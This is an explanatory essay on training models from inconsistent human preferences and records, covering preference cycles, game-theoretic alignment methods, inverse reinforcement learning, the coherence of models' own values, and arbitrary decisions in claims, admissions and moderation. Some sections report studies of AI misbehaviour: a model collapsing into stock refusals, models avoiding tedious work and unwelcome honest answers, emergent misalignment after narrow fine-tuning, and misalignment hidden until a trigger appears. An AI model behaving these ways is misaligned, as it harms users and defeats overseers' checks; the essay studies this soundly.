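Suppose 100 raters each hold one of the three assessors' rankings: 40 rank the responses A, B, C from best to worst; 35 rank them B, C, A; and 25 rank them C, A, B. A then beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. The table shows how often a model fully trained with each method gives each response when there is no penalty for diverging from the original model.

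| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward, all pairs sampled equally | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Stackelberg learning, first answer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Population-proportional learning | 40% | 35% | 25% |

From the same raters with the same opinions, the four methods produce four different policies.

**Nash learning from human feedback**, which researchers at Google DeepMind introduced, treats training as a game between two models. Each tries to produce responses that people prefer to the other's:

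$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ beats } \pi')$$

The solution is a mixture that no opponent can beat more than half the time. In the example, A, B and C each win 50 percent of comparisons against a mixture of 50 percent A, 20 percent B and 30 percent C. If one response beats every other, the method always chooses it, so for the five raters it would choose X, which the majority preferred but the reward model ranked lower.

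The randomness may suit requests for a poem, but it is a drawback for a refund desk, which would again be settling claims by lottery if it drew its answers from a mixture. Koriyama and Liang (2026), in *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment*, also object that the method is pessimistic, since it prepares for the worst possible opponent and a company answering customers has no opponent. In their method, the model starts from one response and repeatedly moves to another that people tend to prefer to the current one.

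**Stackelberg learning**, the method of Pásztor and colleagues, makes the players move in turn. A leader gives an answer, and a follower sees it and tries to improve on it. Without the charge for leaving the original model, the objective is

$$\max_\pi \min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi,\; y'\sim\omega(\cdot\mid y)}\big[P(y \text{ beats } y')\big]$$

where $\omega$ is the follower's policy. The leader picks the answer whose worst defeat is narrowest. That is A, which loses to C by 60 to 40, while B loses to A by 65 to 35 and C loses to B by 75 to 25. The follower then offers C in reply to A, A in reply to B, and B in reply to C, so a dissatisfied user who keeps asking will see all three within three answers. If the three groups of raters were equally large, three draws from the Nash mixture would include a given user's favorite only 70 percent of the time.

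Pásztor and colleagues trained a small language model with each approach and had a preference model judge the answers. The follower's answers beat a reward-trained model's in 66 percent of comparisons and a Nash-trained model's in 59 percent, but using the follower requires generating a second answer. The leader's answers only tied with the Nash-trained model's. In a larger test with an 8-billion-parameter model, the follower won more often than the leader on a chat benchmark (45 percent against 35) but followed checkable instructions less reliably (62 percent against 72).

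Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, keep the score and **add a cyclic part** to it:

$$s(y_i, y_j) = r(y_i) - r(y_j) + v_i^{\top} W v_j$$

Each response has a score $r$ and a vector $v$, and the matrix $W$ makes the last term change sign when the two responses are swapped. In two dimensions, that term can be a constant times the sine of the angle from one vector to the other. If the vectors for A, B and C point 120 degrees apart, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, all by the same amount. With a constant of 0.80 and tied scores, the model reproduces the three assessors' two-thirds majorities. It needs only modest computation because it processes each response once instead of processing every pair. But the model only improves the description of the preferences, and the developer still needs a game or some other rule to choose a response.

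**Population-proportional learning** gives up on finding one winner. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, want each response to appear about as often as people rank it first. Comparisons don't reveal those shares directly, but they do limit them. Everyone who ranks a response first prefers it to each rival, so the share of such people can't exceed the response's result in its worst pairing. Kim and colleagues call this limit $u_i$ and give each response a probability in proportion to it:

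$$u_i = \min_{j \ne i} P(y_i \text{ beats } y_j) \qquad\qquad \pi(y_i) = \frac{u_i}{\sum_j u_j}$$

In the example, the limits are 40, 35 and 25 percent, which happen to be the true shares. In general, the method only approximates the true shares.

No method can both be proportional in this sense and always choose a response that beats all others. If 60 percent of people rank X first, X wins every pairing, but proportionality requires giving the other 40 percent's favorite some chance. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that shifts probability toward the responses with the highest limits. At the extreme of this setting, the method always gives the response whose worst defeat is narrowest, which is the Stackelberg leader's choice.

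Kim and colleagues measured the tradeoff on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The purely proportional method beat a random choice of film in 60 percent of comparisons, against 78 percent for a single reward and 77 percent for Nash learning. But it recommended every film at least 49 percent as often as the film's share of first places warranted. For the other two methods that figure was zero, because they never recommended some people's favorites. Kim and colleagues say the proportional method takes about as much computing as ordinary reward-based training, and that nobody yet has a reliable way to measure proportionality in a language model's free-form answers.

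### How often real preferences go in circles

Human raters often disagree about chatbot answers. The labelers who compared answers for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following model of 2022, agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time. Anthropic reported that same year that its researchers and crowdworkers agreed about 63 percent of the time.

These rates limit how common cycles can be, but they don't show how common cycles are. A person with a consistent ranking can side with at most two of the three majorities in a three-way cycle, so the three majorities add up to at most 200 percent. It follows that two randomly chosen raters agree, on average, on at most two-thirds of the comparisons within the cycle. If raters agree 73 percent of the time, their comparisons can't all belong to such cycles. Cycles can still occur among answers of similar quality, where votes are close.

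Pásztor and colleagues found cycles for 57 percent of prompts, but their voters were five reward models rather than people, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Each prompt also had 20 answers, which form 1,140 triples. If five voters ranked the answers at random, about 7 percent of those triples would be cyclic, or roughly 79 per prompt. In the actual data, 43 percent of prompts had no cycle of any length and another 33 percent had fewer than ten. So even five voters built to value different things mostly produced preferences close to a ranking.

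*Beyond Arrow* (2026) reports an even higher rate, with cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test for language models. Its voters are also non-human. Each is a measure, such as accuracy, running time or output length, that ranks the models being tested. Fast models are often not the accurate ones, so the measures can be expected to conflict. A subject counted as cyclic if any three of the measures produced a single cycle.

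Other results suggest that cycles matter little for the trained model. In the example that Huang and colleagues highlight, which used a small model, adding a cyclic part improved results on a benchmark for reward models by only 1.23 percent. Koriyama and Liang prove that Nash learning and their own method end up close to the ordinary reward-based solution if the part of people's preferences that no score can express is small. The first step of both methods approximately reproduces that solution, and the second captures most of the difference. Koriyama and Liang did not measure how large the cyclic part is in human data.

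A win for Nash or Stackelberg learning also doesn't show that cycles were the problem. In the experiment by Pásztor and colleagues, the reward-trained model had collapsed into repeating a stock refusal to discuss politics, which would lose to most sensible answers whether or not the judges' preferences formed cycles.

None of these studies counts cycles among people who compared the same set of chatbot answers, so we don't know how often they occur there. Uneven sampling and Borda counting are more pressing concerns for a company about to train on its own comparisons. There was no cycle among the five raters who preferred X, but the reward model still scored Y higher.

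## Whether inconsistent behavior yields coherent values

A reward model learns from comparisons that people make on request. Most records instead show what people did at work, and a developer may hope to infer the organization's goals from them. A model that had learned those goals could handle cases the organization's staff never saw and avoid repeating their mistakes. Whether anyone can infer goals from inconsistent behavior is partly a mathematical question, but it takes experiments to find out whether models trained on inconsistent material end up with consistent goals of their own.

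### Inferring goals from behavior

Reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores each action in each situation, and looks for behavior that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with the behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Early methods assumed that people act as well as possible. Most later ones assume only that people choose better options more often, as Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) recount in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. If $r(a)$ is the value of option $a$, the usual formula is

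$$P(a) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{\sum_b e^{r(b)}}$$

With two options, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Researchers call a person who fits it noisily rational.

For the claims office, the method turns the pooled model's points system into a coherent set of values, in which documents and punctuality each add ln 5, or about 1.6 points, to the value of approval. The method treats the office as indifferent about mixed claims, although Ana and Ben hold firm, opposite views on them.

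### Separating goals from errors

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$, which is what the person wants, and a planner $p$, which is the procedure that turns those wants into behavior, including any biases. Together they produce the person's policy $\pi$:

$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$. Ana approves documented claims and refuses the rest, and at least four accounts of her fit this perfectly.

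| What Ana wants | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| To approve documented claims and refuse others | She does what she wants |
| To refuse documented claims and approve others | She always does the opposite of what she wants |
| Nothing in particular | She follows a fixed habit |
| To pay honest claimants | She trusts documents too much as a sign of honesty |

All four predict the same decision on every claim, so reading more of Ana's files would not help tell them apart. But they imply very different tasks for a model meant to help her. If she wants to pay honest claimants, the model should look for better evidence of honesty. If she always does the opposite of what she wants, it should reverse all her decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann show that any reward function can fit any behavior, given a suitable planner. Whatever a model then does, its shortfall under some possible goal is at least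 half the largest shortfall any model could have.

Most people would dismiss the second and third accounts as contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a standard justification for this, Occam's razor (the preference for simple explanations), doesn't help. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written $K$, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. Ana's case can illustrate the three steps of their proof.

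1. Any complete account of Ana contains her rule, because running the planner on the reward function produces it. A program for the account therefore needs only a short extra instruction to output the rule, so $K(\pi) \le K(p,R) + c$ for a small constant $c$.
2. Her rule, in turn, is enough to build the first three accounts with short instructions. For the first, give one point to whatever the rule prescribes and zero to anything else, and let Ana pick the higher score. For the second, reverse the sign of the scores and let her pick the lower one. For the third, let her follow the rule and want nothing.
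3. Each of these three accounts is therefore at most slightly longer than the shortest account that fits her decisions.

The fourth account is the kind a colleague might give. It is probably much longer, because it has to specify what honesty is and how far Ana overrates documents in each situation. The opposite account, in which Ana wants to refuse honest claimants and reliably fails, is almost the same length, so we can't determine which of the two is true by preferring short explanations.

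The proof assumes a programming language in which the extra instructions are short, which seems reasonable. The claim that realistic accounts are much longer is a conjecture. Armstrong and Mindermann support it with evidence that judgments of rationality depend on more than the behavior itself. For example, Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently in one study, and people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions.

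A model can still imitate Ana, since predicting her next decision requires only $\pi$. The difficulty arises when a developer wants the model to correct her or to act in situations she never faced.

### Adding assumptions about people

People often agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as an error. They call these normative assumptions and argue that a model needs some too. A developer who uses an organization's appeal rulings to tell its errors from its goals is assuming that the appeals panel corrects errors and doesn't just have different goals.

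One option is to build known biases into the model. In two papers from 2015, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman inferred people's preferences together with particular biases, such as planning only a few steps ahead or putting too much weight on the near future. An official might want to settle every claim but put off the difficult ones until the deadline has passed and then have to refuse them. A developer who assumed noisy rationality would conclude that this official dislikes difficult claims. Including procrastination in the model could correct this, but only if the developer thought of it.

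Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the biases instead. They started with a planner close to noisy rationality and let it adapt to a systematically irrational agent, or learned the planner from tasks where the reward was known. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this a promising first attempt. An organization could try something similar by learning from audited claims how its officials err, then correcting for those errors in the other claims. It would have to assume that officials err in the same way on claims nobody audited.

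Chan, Critch and Dragan argue in *Human irrationality* (2021) that irrational behavior can provide more information about what people want than rational behavior does, if the model of their irrationality is correct. Suppose a noisily rational official approves 95 percent of one type of claim and 60 percent of another. The implied difference in value between approval and refusal, measured in log-odds, is 2.9 for the first type and 0.4 for the second, so the official's error rates indicate how much each decision matters. A perfectly consistent official with the same values would approve every claim of both types, which would show only that approval is better.

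Chan, Critch and Dragan also warn that wrongly assuming rationality can produce worse conclusions than ignoring the behavior. The same caution applies to assuming the wrong kind of irrationality. If the 60 percent came from a strict rule replacing a lenient one partway through the year, the official never had a weak preference.

### Preferences that become more consistent with scale

Language models learn from text by many people with conflicting goals, so the models' choices might conflict too. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Utility Engineering*. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or global poverty falling by 10 percent, and had 23 models choose between pairs of them. In most experiments they asked each question ten times, and they presented the options in both orders.

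They then fitted a utility to each outcome, a number that is higher for outcomes the model prefers. In their formula, each utility varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$:

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The better this formula predicts choices it was not fitted to, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

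A utility function fitted the preferences of larger models better. In the largest models, fewer than 1 percent of triples of options formed a preference cycle, compared with the quarter expected if a model chose at random. Larger models also valued a gamble closer to the average utility of its possible results. When they answered open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest gave the answer with the highest fitted utility more than 60 percent of the time. Larger models also had more similar preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues tentatively attribute to overlap in training data.

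Some of the preferences were disturbing. By their calculation, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, which presumably nobody at OpenAI intended.

Mazeika and colleagues found that the rankings of GPT-4o and a smaller version of it stayed similar across seven languages, different phrasings, misspellings and different option labels. But when a model had no clear preference, it often chose by label, with GPT-4o favoring "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoring "B". They interpret this habit as the models' way of expressing indifference, and average over both orders of the options, which turns it into a 50–50 preference. They point out that averaging makes the utilities fit much better. But averaging would also cancel a meaningless habit, so the better fit is weak evidence for their interpretation.

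### Preferences that change with the question

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) found much less stability. They gave five leading models 180 opinion-survey questions and changed only the format, for example by listing the answers in reverse or asking for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human survey data.

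Khan and colleagues also used GPT-4o to repeat the comparison of lives from different countries. When it had to choose a side, it ranked some countries above others, much as Mazeika and colleagues had found. When it could answer "no preference", it did so for every pair of countries. Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers result largely from how researchers ask.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. A model's ranking can be stable across many versions of a forced choice and still be so weak that it disappears once the model can decline to choose. The neutral answer may not reflect the model's values any better than the ranking does, because developers train assistants to treat people equally, and GPT-4o may have learned to give that answer whenever the question is explicit. A company that uses a model to rank claims or applicants forces it to choose, so the forced ranking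 may matter there even if the model would answer neutrally when asked directly.

### From choices to work

Hypothetical choices have no consequences for a model, so Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles. When the models chose which questions to answer, the correlation between capability and the frequency of cycles was −0.67. Some models strongly favored the first or second position regardless of content. With those models excluded, the correlation was −0.60 for questions and only −0.25 for professional tasks, and the −0.25 could easily be chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because choosing by position is incoherent too. That is reasonable, but some of the apparent growth in coherence may come from more capable models choosing by position less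 often.

The models also avoided tedious work and questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. Neither preference would help a developer sell an assistant, and Wang and colleagues doubt that anyone deliberately trained the models to have them. They could not compare the models with versions from before assistant training, so they can't say whether the preferences came from the original text or from later training.

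Coherent preferences don't necessarily motivate a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested seven models whose fitted utilities predicted 94.4 percent of their held-out choices. Each model did writing tasks, such as an essay or a grant abstract, after being told that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work done for an outcome the model ranked highly beat work done for one it ranked low in 51.2 percent of comparisons, which is no better than chance.

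Versions written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8 percent of comparisons, so the models could do better work. They also wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman therefore warn against treating a coherent ranking as evidence of goals that drive behavior elsewhere.

Consistency can also have a simpler source than stable attitudes. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) suggests that newer models may give steadier answers about gambles because they calculate the expected value, which is the same however the question is worded. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026), Buchanan and Foster distinguish being coherent about the economic content of a choice from being unaffected by its irrelevant features. A model can rank gambles sensibly and still be influenced by their labels.

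### Errors in long tasks

A model that chooses consistently between two options may still act erratically over a long task. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied this in *The Hot Mess of AI*, by running models repeatedly on the same tasks and splitting their errors into bias and variance:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} \qquad\qquad \text{error-incoherence} = \frac{\text{variance}}{\text{error}}$$

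Bowman's theory of managers uses the same split. The manager who lost 100 units to bias and 900 to scatter has an error-incoherence of 90 percent. A model that always makes the same mistake has an error-incoherence of zero.

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI reasoning models and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were more erratic but about as accurate.

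Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and on easy questions a smaller share of those errors came from variance. On the hardest questions that share stayed level or rose, though the trend was noisy. Averaging several attempts reduced the variance in proportion to their number. That works for a question with one answer, but not for an action an agent has already taken, such as sending a refund.

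Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As the networks grew, their bias fell much faster than their variance. They seem to have learned the right target before they learned to pursue it consistently. The program they imitated was perfectly consistent, so incoherent behavior doesn't require incoherent training data.

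Hägele and colleagues expect failures of advanced AI to look more like industrial accidents than like steady pursuit of a wrong goal. But the models they tested are old by late 2026, and every task on which they measured bias had a known right answer and a training objective they considered sound. They worry that bias would dominate if the objective were wrong. A model trained to match an organization's past decisions could easily have a wrong objective. If the organization habitually underpaid claimants, a more capable model would underpay them more reliably.

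### When bad conduct spreads

Ana and Ben disagree, but neither does anything wrong. Real archives also contain negligence and deceit, and a model trained on them can learn more than how to repeat those particular acts. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

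*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) found the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When someone who needed money quickly asked for ideas, a model trained only on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice. The effect also appeared when reinforcement learning rewarded bad answers, although the model then saw only a score and no examples of bad conduct.

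Wang and colleagues' explanation resembles the way a model infers an author from text. Malicious characters that a model has learned to imitate are more likely to give bad advice, so training on bad advice strengthens such a character and the rest of its behavior. The researchers found an internal feature that responds to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this feature made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better.

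Wang and colleagues tested how much bad data this takes by varying its share of a 6,000-example training set. Misconduct appeared in their tests when 25 percent of the health advice was wrong, but for code, it appeared only when 75 percent was insecure. The internal feature had already become more active at 5 percent bad data, so auditors who only question the model could miss an early change.

The effect was much weaker with ordinary human mistakes. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on vulnerable code from public repositories, wrong answers to mathematics problems and other flawed material written by people. Some of the models gave misaligned answers, but those models had also become incoherent. Among models that still answered coherently, less than 1 percent of answers were misaligned. Training on flawed material was only slightly worse than training on comparable good material. These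 datasets are the closest in this line of research to an organization's files, though none records an organization's decisions.

Low rates of misconduct are hard to interpret. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for stronger evidence in misalignment research, describes models fine-tuned on two harmless datasets, one expressing aesthetic preferences and the other a liking for things like toilet humor. The models gave misaligned answers 5.9 and 4.5 percent of the time, compared with 4.0 percent in an earlier study that used deliberately bad code. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) points out that measured rates also depend on where researchers set the cutoff for a bad answer.

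Wang and colleagues reversed the effect easily. After further training on 120 examples of secure code, a model trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers only 0.1 percent of the time. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies, including mixing in harmless data and later training on good answers, can hide the misaligned behavior until something in the context triggers it. For a model trained on a company's archive, the trigger might be a prompt that resembles the files of the department that behaved badly.

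### Imitation, incoherent values and new values

Three claims about a model trained on inconsistent records are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that it imitates incoherent behavior, that it has incoherent values, and that it has acquired coherent values that nobody in the organization held.

**Imitating incoherent behavior** means giving the different answers that different officials would have given. Researchers have tested this on real institutional records, but with simple predictive models. Zambrano's models of French custody rulings and the decision trees for Harris County magistrates both captured differences between individual judges. The evidence for language models comes mostly from artificial texts, such as Andreas's encyclopedia, whose authors contradict one another. A language model that can write both Ana's letters and Ben's may have no view of its own about claims.

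A model has incoherent values if its own preferences conflict even when nothing in the prompt tells it whom to imitate. Preferences that form a cycle (A over B, B over C, C over A) or reverse when a question is reworded are evidence of this, although rewording may also change which character the model plays. The studies of preferences tested general-purpose assistants, and no study cited here trained a model on an organization's records and then measured its preferences.

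A model could in principle acquire coherent values that nobody held. The points system that inverse reinforcement learning attributes to the claims office is coherent, though none of the three officials uses it. But a rule for deciding claims is not yet a value. A model that valued punctuality might also favor punctual job applicants or refuse to extend a deadline. Emergent misalignment shows that narrow training can have broad effects like these, but the strong ones came from examples that researchers had deliberately made bad, and the resulting character was probably already in the model. None of the studies cited here tested this claim on organizational records either.

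To test this directly, a developer could train one copy of a model on an office's real files and another on the same cases decided by a single rule, then compare the two copies' choices and their work on unrelated tasks. The developer would have to repeat the comparison with several rules, including Ana's and Ben's, to separate the effect of inconsistency from the effect of the particular rule.

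## Arbitrary decisions

In the claims office, a small surplus of approvals or refusals in the files determines how a model that gives its most likely answer treats mixed claims. A developer who trains on one year's files may therefore get a model that follows Ana's rule, and after retraining on the next year's files may get one that follows Ben's. The two models disagree on half of all claims, but each matches the office's next decision 67 percent of the time, so their accuracy gives the developer no reason to prefer either one.

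Equally accurate models can decide the same case differently, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. If a claimant's outcome depends on which of these models the office installed, the decision is arbitrary, even though the installed model always gives the same answer for the same facts.

### Ambiguity and discrepancy

Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, proposed two ways to measure the problem. Let $h_0$ be the model that a developer would normally deploy and $R(h_0)$ its error rate. The competing models, $S_\epsilon$, are all those with an error rate of at most $R(h_0) + \epsilon$. Ambiguity is the share of the $n$ cases for which at least one competing model gives a different answer:

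$$\alpha_\epsilon = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of answers that would change if the developer switched to a single competing model:

$$\delta_\epsilon = \max_{h \in S_\epsilon} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[h(x_i) \ne h_0(x_i)]$$

In the claims office, ambiguity and discrepancy are both 50 percent. They differ in an example by Marx and colleagues with 100 cases and two yes-or-no features, where the right answer is yes if exactly one feature is present. A model that adds up weighted features and applies a cutoff can get at most 75 cases right, and four different models of this kind reach that maximum. Any two of the four disagree on 50 cases, so discrepancy is 50 percent. But no case gets the same answer from all four, so ambiguity is 100 percent.

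The labels in that example are perfectly consistent, and the conflict arises because the models are too simple for the rule. Inconsistent records are therefore only one cause of multiplicity, but they leave a lot of room for it. Two models can give different yes-or-no answers only where one of them is wrong, so

$$\delta_\epsilon \le 2R(h_0) + \epsilon$$

If two models each reproduce an office's decisions with 2 percent error, they can disagree with each other on at most 4 percent of cases. In the claims office, no model can match more than 67 percent of decisions, so the limit for two models with the best possible accuracy is two-thirds.

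Marx and colleagues measured multiplicity in eight datasets used to predict whether US defendants and released prisoners would be rearrested or miss a court date. The labels in these datasets record what people did, not what an official decided, but people with the same recorded facts still behaved differently. Among models within 1 percentage point of the best error rate, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent across the datasets. For general rearrest in COMPAS, a much-studied set of defendants' records named after a commercial risk score, the best model was wrong about a third of the time, ambiguity was 44 percent, and discrepancy was 17 percent.

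An ordinary search would have missed most of this. When Marx and colleagues fitted 1,100 models with standard software, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent and a discrepancy of 7 percent. They also added another criterion, the smallest racial gap in accuracy, but 102 of the competing models were still nearly tied.

Ambiguity can differ by race. For violent rearrest, it was 72.9 percent for African Americans and 37.2 percent for white defendants. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022), which studies risk scores instead of yes-or-no predictions, reports ambiguity for rearrest of 39 percent for African Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanic people. The group with the most ambiguity differs between the studies, so a developer would have to measure it by group for each model.

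### What ordinary retraining changes

Ambiguity counts a person even if only one unusual model disagrees. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, instead ask how often two models from the same training process would agree about that person. They train $B$ models on random resamples of the data. If $B_1$ of them say yes and $B_0$ say no, the person's self-consistency is

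$$SC = 1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}$$

The agreement score for a case is 1 if all the models agree and about 0.5 if they split evenly. With 101 random forests, nearly a quarter of the test cases in COMPAS scored close to 0.5, and about half scored below 0.7, the score for a split of roughly 82 to 18. In Adult, a standard dataset for predicting income, most cases scored above 0.9.

| Measure | Claims office | COMPAS |
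|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 44% |
| Discrepancy | 50% | 17% |
| Self-consistency | 1 for clear-cut claims, 0.5 for mixed ones | About 0.5 for nearly a quarter of cases |

Self-consistency doesn't measure accuracy, since retrained models can agree perfectly on a wrong answer.

In *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation*, Gomez, Machado and colleagues (2024) tested language models that flag toxic posts. They fine-tuned one model 40 times on the same data, changing only the random seed, and kept the 35 versions that were about as accurate as a published version. At least two of the 35 disagreed on 34.2 percent of test statements. For a second model, with 16 versions, at least two disagreed on 23.9 percent.

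Gomez and colleagues overstate this by comparing it to a judge who flips a coin in 34 percent of cases. If a third of the answers were fair coin flips, two randomly chosen versions would disagree on about 17 percent of statements. The trained versions disagreed on 8.3 percent, because a typical contested statement divided them 86 to 14. The 34.2 percent would also grow if the researchers trained more versions. The 8.3 percent is the better average figure for someone who wants to know whether a different seed would have changed the verdict on their post. The models are also small and old by the standards of late 2026.

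The versions disagreed more often about statements that had divided the human annotators, although the training data did not show which statements those were. But they also disagreed about statements on which the annotators were unanimous. So some of the arbitrariness reflects human disagreement, and some comes from training. Tao and Shokri (2025) also point out in *Machine Learning from Explanations* that a model given labels without reasons can learn any rule that fits them.

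The problem extends beyond courts and moderation to medicine. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that medical models with small differences in training made different predictions for the same patient, even though their overall performance was statistically indistinguishable.

### Four systems trained on past selections

In the 1980s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London screened applicants with a program that a staff member had written to imitate the selection panel. The program's gradings correlated 90 to 95 percent with the panel's. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality found that the program marked down women and applicants whose names looked non-European, which may have kept as many as 60 people a year from getting an interview. The program had copied the panel's bias along with its standards. It may also have made that bias harder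 to escape, because an applicant might have reached a fairer assessor on the panel, while the program applied its deductions to every applicant in those groups.

The computer science department at the University of Texas at Austin used a system called GRADE to help review PhD applications. Austin Waters and Risto Miikkulainen trained it on the admissions committee's past decisions, and it estimated how likely the committee was to admit each new applicant. Reviewers could then spend most of their time on borderline files. Waters and Miikkulainen reported that this cut total reviewing time by at least 74 percent. Critics objected that the system would perpetuate the committee's old preferences. The department stopped using it in 2020 and said it had become too hard to maintain. GRADE was built to predict the committee's own decisions, so a high score could not show that the committee had been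 choosing well.

From 2017 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam ranked welfare recipients for fraud investigations with a model trained on 12,707 earlier investigations. The model predicted whether investigators would find a violation, and its training data did not separate fraud from honest mistakes. Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model and reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. Experts they consulted thought its predictions were little better than guesses. Some of the inputs were caseworkers' subjective impressions, so inconsistent judgments entered the data through the inputs as well as the labels. The data also covered only people the city had investigated, which is the same selective labels problem that lenders face with refused applicants.

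Unlike these three cases, a fourth shows how many people would have received a different result from an equally good model. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) built two models for a selective US university, one trained on its admissions decisions from the 2020–21 cycle and the other on decisions from that cycle and the one before. On a standard scale where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, they scored 86.9 and 87.8 at predicting decisions held back from training. Each model sorted applicants into ten equal bands by their predicted chance of admission. They put 73.2 percent of 19,545 applicants in different bands, with an average gap of 1.5 bands across all applicants.

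Admissions officers saw one of the two scores, chosen at random, next to each application. Where the scores differed, showing the higher one raised the admission rate by 0.42 percentage points, which could easily be chance. Lee and colleagues conclude that the officers' decisions were largely unaffected by which model produced the score.

The result is reassuring but less precise than it sounds. About 4 percent of these applicants got in when officers saw the lower score. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect of showing the higher score runs from a drop of about 0.2 percentage points to a rise of about 1.1, so the higher score could have improved an applicant's chances by a quarter. The officers read the whole application and had no duty to follow the score. If an office let a model decide on its own, the choice of model would determine the outcome for everyone on whom the models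 disagreed.

### Whether an arbitrary decision wrongs anyone

In *The Algorithmic Leviathan*, Creel and Hellman (2022) argue that a single arbitrary decision, such as denying someone a job or a loan because of a random seed, usually wrongs nobody. In their view, if "arbitrary" means that the decision followed no rule, a complaint about arbitrariness fails because an algorithm is a rule. If it means that the applicant could not have predicted the decision, the applicant has a claim only if the employer announced its criteria or made a promise, and then the wrong is the broken promise.

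Creel and Hellman think that calling an employer's decision arbitrary most plausibly means that the employer used a tool that serves its own aims badly. But they argue that employers don't have a duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. An employer who picks people for their purple shoelaces is foolish but hasn't wronged the applicants it rejected. Creel and Hellman make exceptions for reasons that are wrong in themselves, such as race, and for settings where people have a right to accuracy, such as criminal justice.

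Their argument covers decisions for which no specific criteria exist, mainly in hiring and lending. Many of the records in question come from offices of another kind. A passenger whose flight qualifies for a refund is owed the money, and an airline that refuses because of a chance imbalance in old files has failed to pay a debt. For such offices the position of Gomez and colleagues fits better. They start from international human rights law, under which a state may restrict speech only as the law provides. A judge who flips a coin violates that requirement even if the coin happens to land on the correct verdict. (They acknowledge that this law binds states directly and companies mostly through national legislation.)

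### The same person refused everywhere

Creel and Hellman do object to arbitrariness when many institutions share it. If one employer's model rejects good applicants for an accidental reason, they can apply elsewhere. If most employers use the same model, or different models trained on the same data, that accident can shut the same people out of a whole field. They consider exclusion on that scale a harm that needs a justification. An arbitrary rule has none, and a rule that serves the employers' aims has only a weak one, which may not be enough.

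Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, turned this concern into a measurement. They divide the share of people whom every system fails by the share to expect if the systems failed people independently:

$$H = \frac{P(\text{all } k \text{ systems fail the same person})}{\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\text{system } i \text{ fails a person})}$$

Suppose three employers each wrongly reject 20 percent of good applicants. If their errors are independent, 0.8 percent of good applicants get three rejections and $H$ is 1. If all three reject the same people, 20 percent get three rejections and $H$ is 25, even though each employer's error rate is the same.

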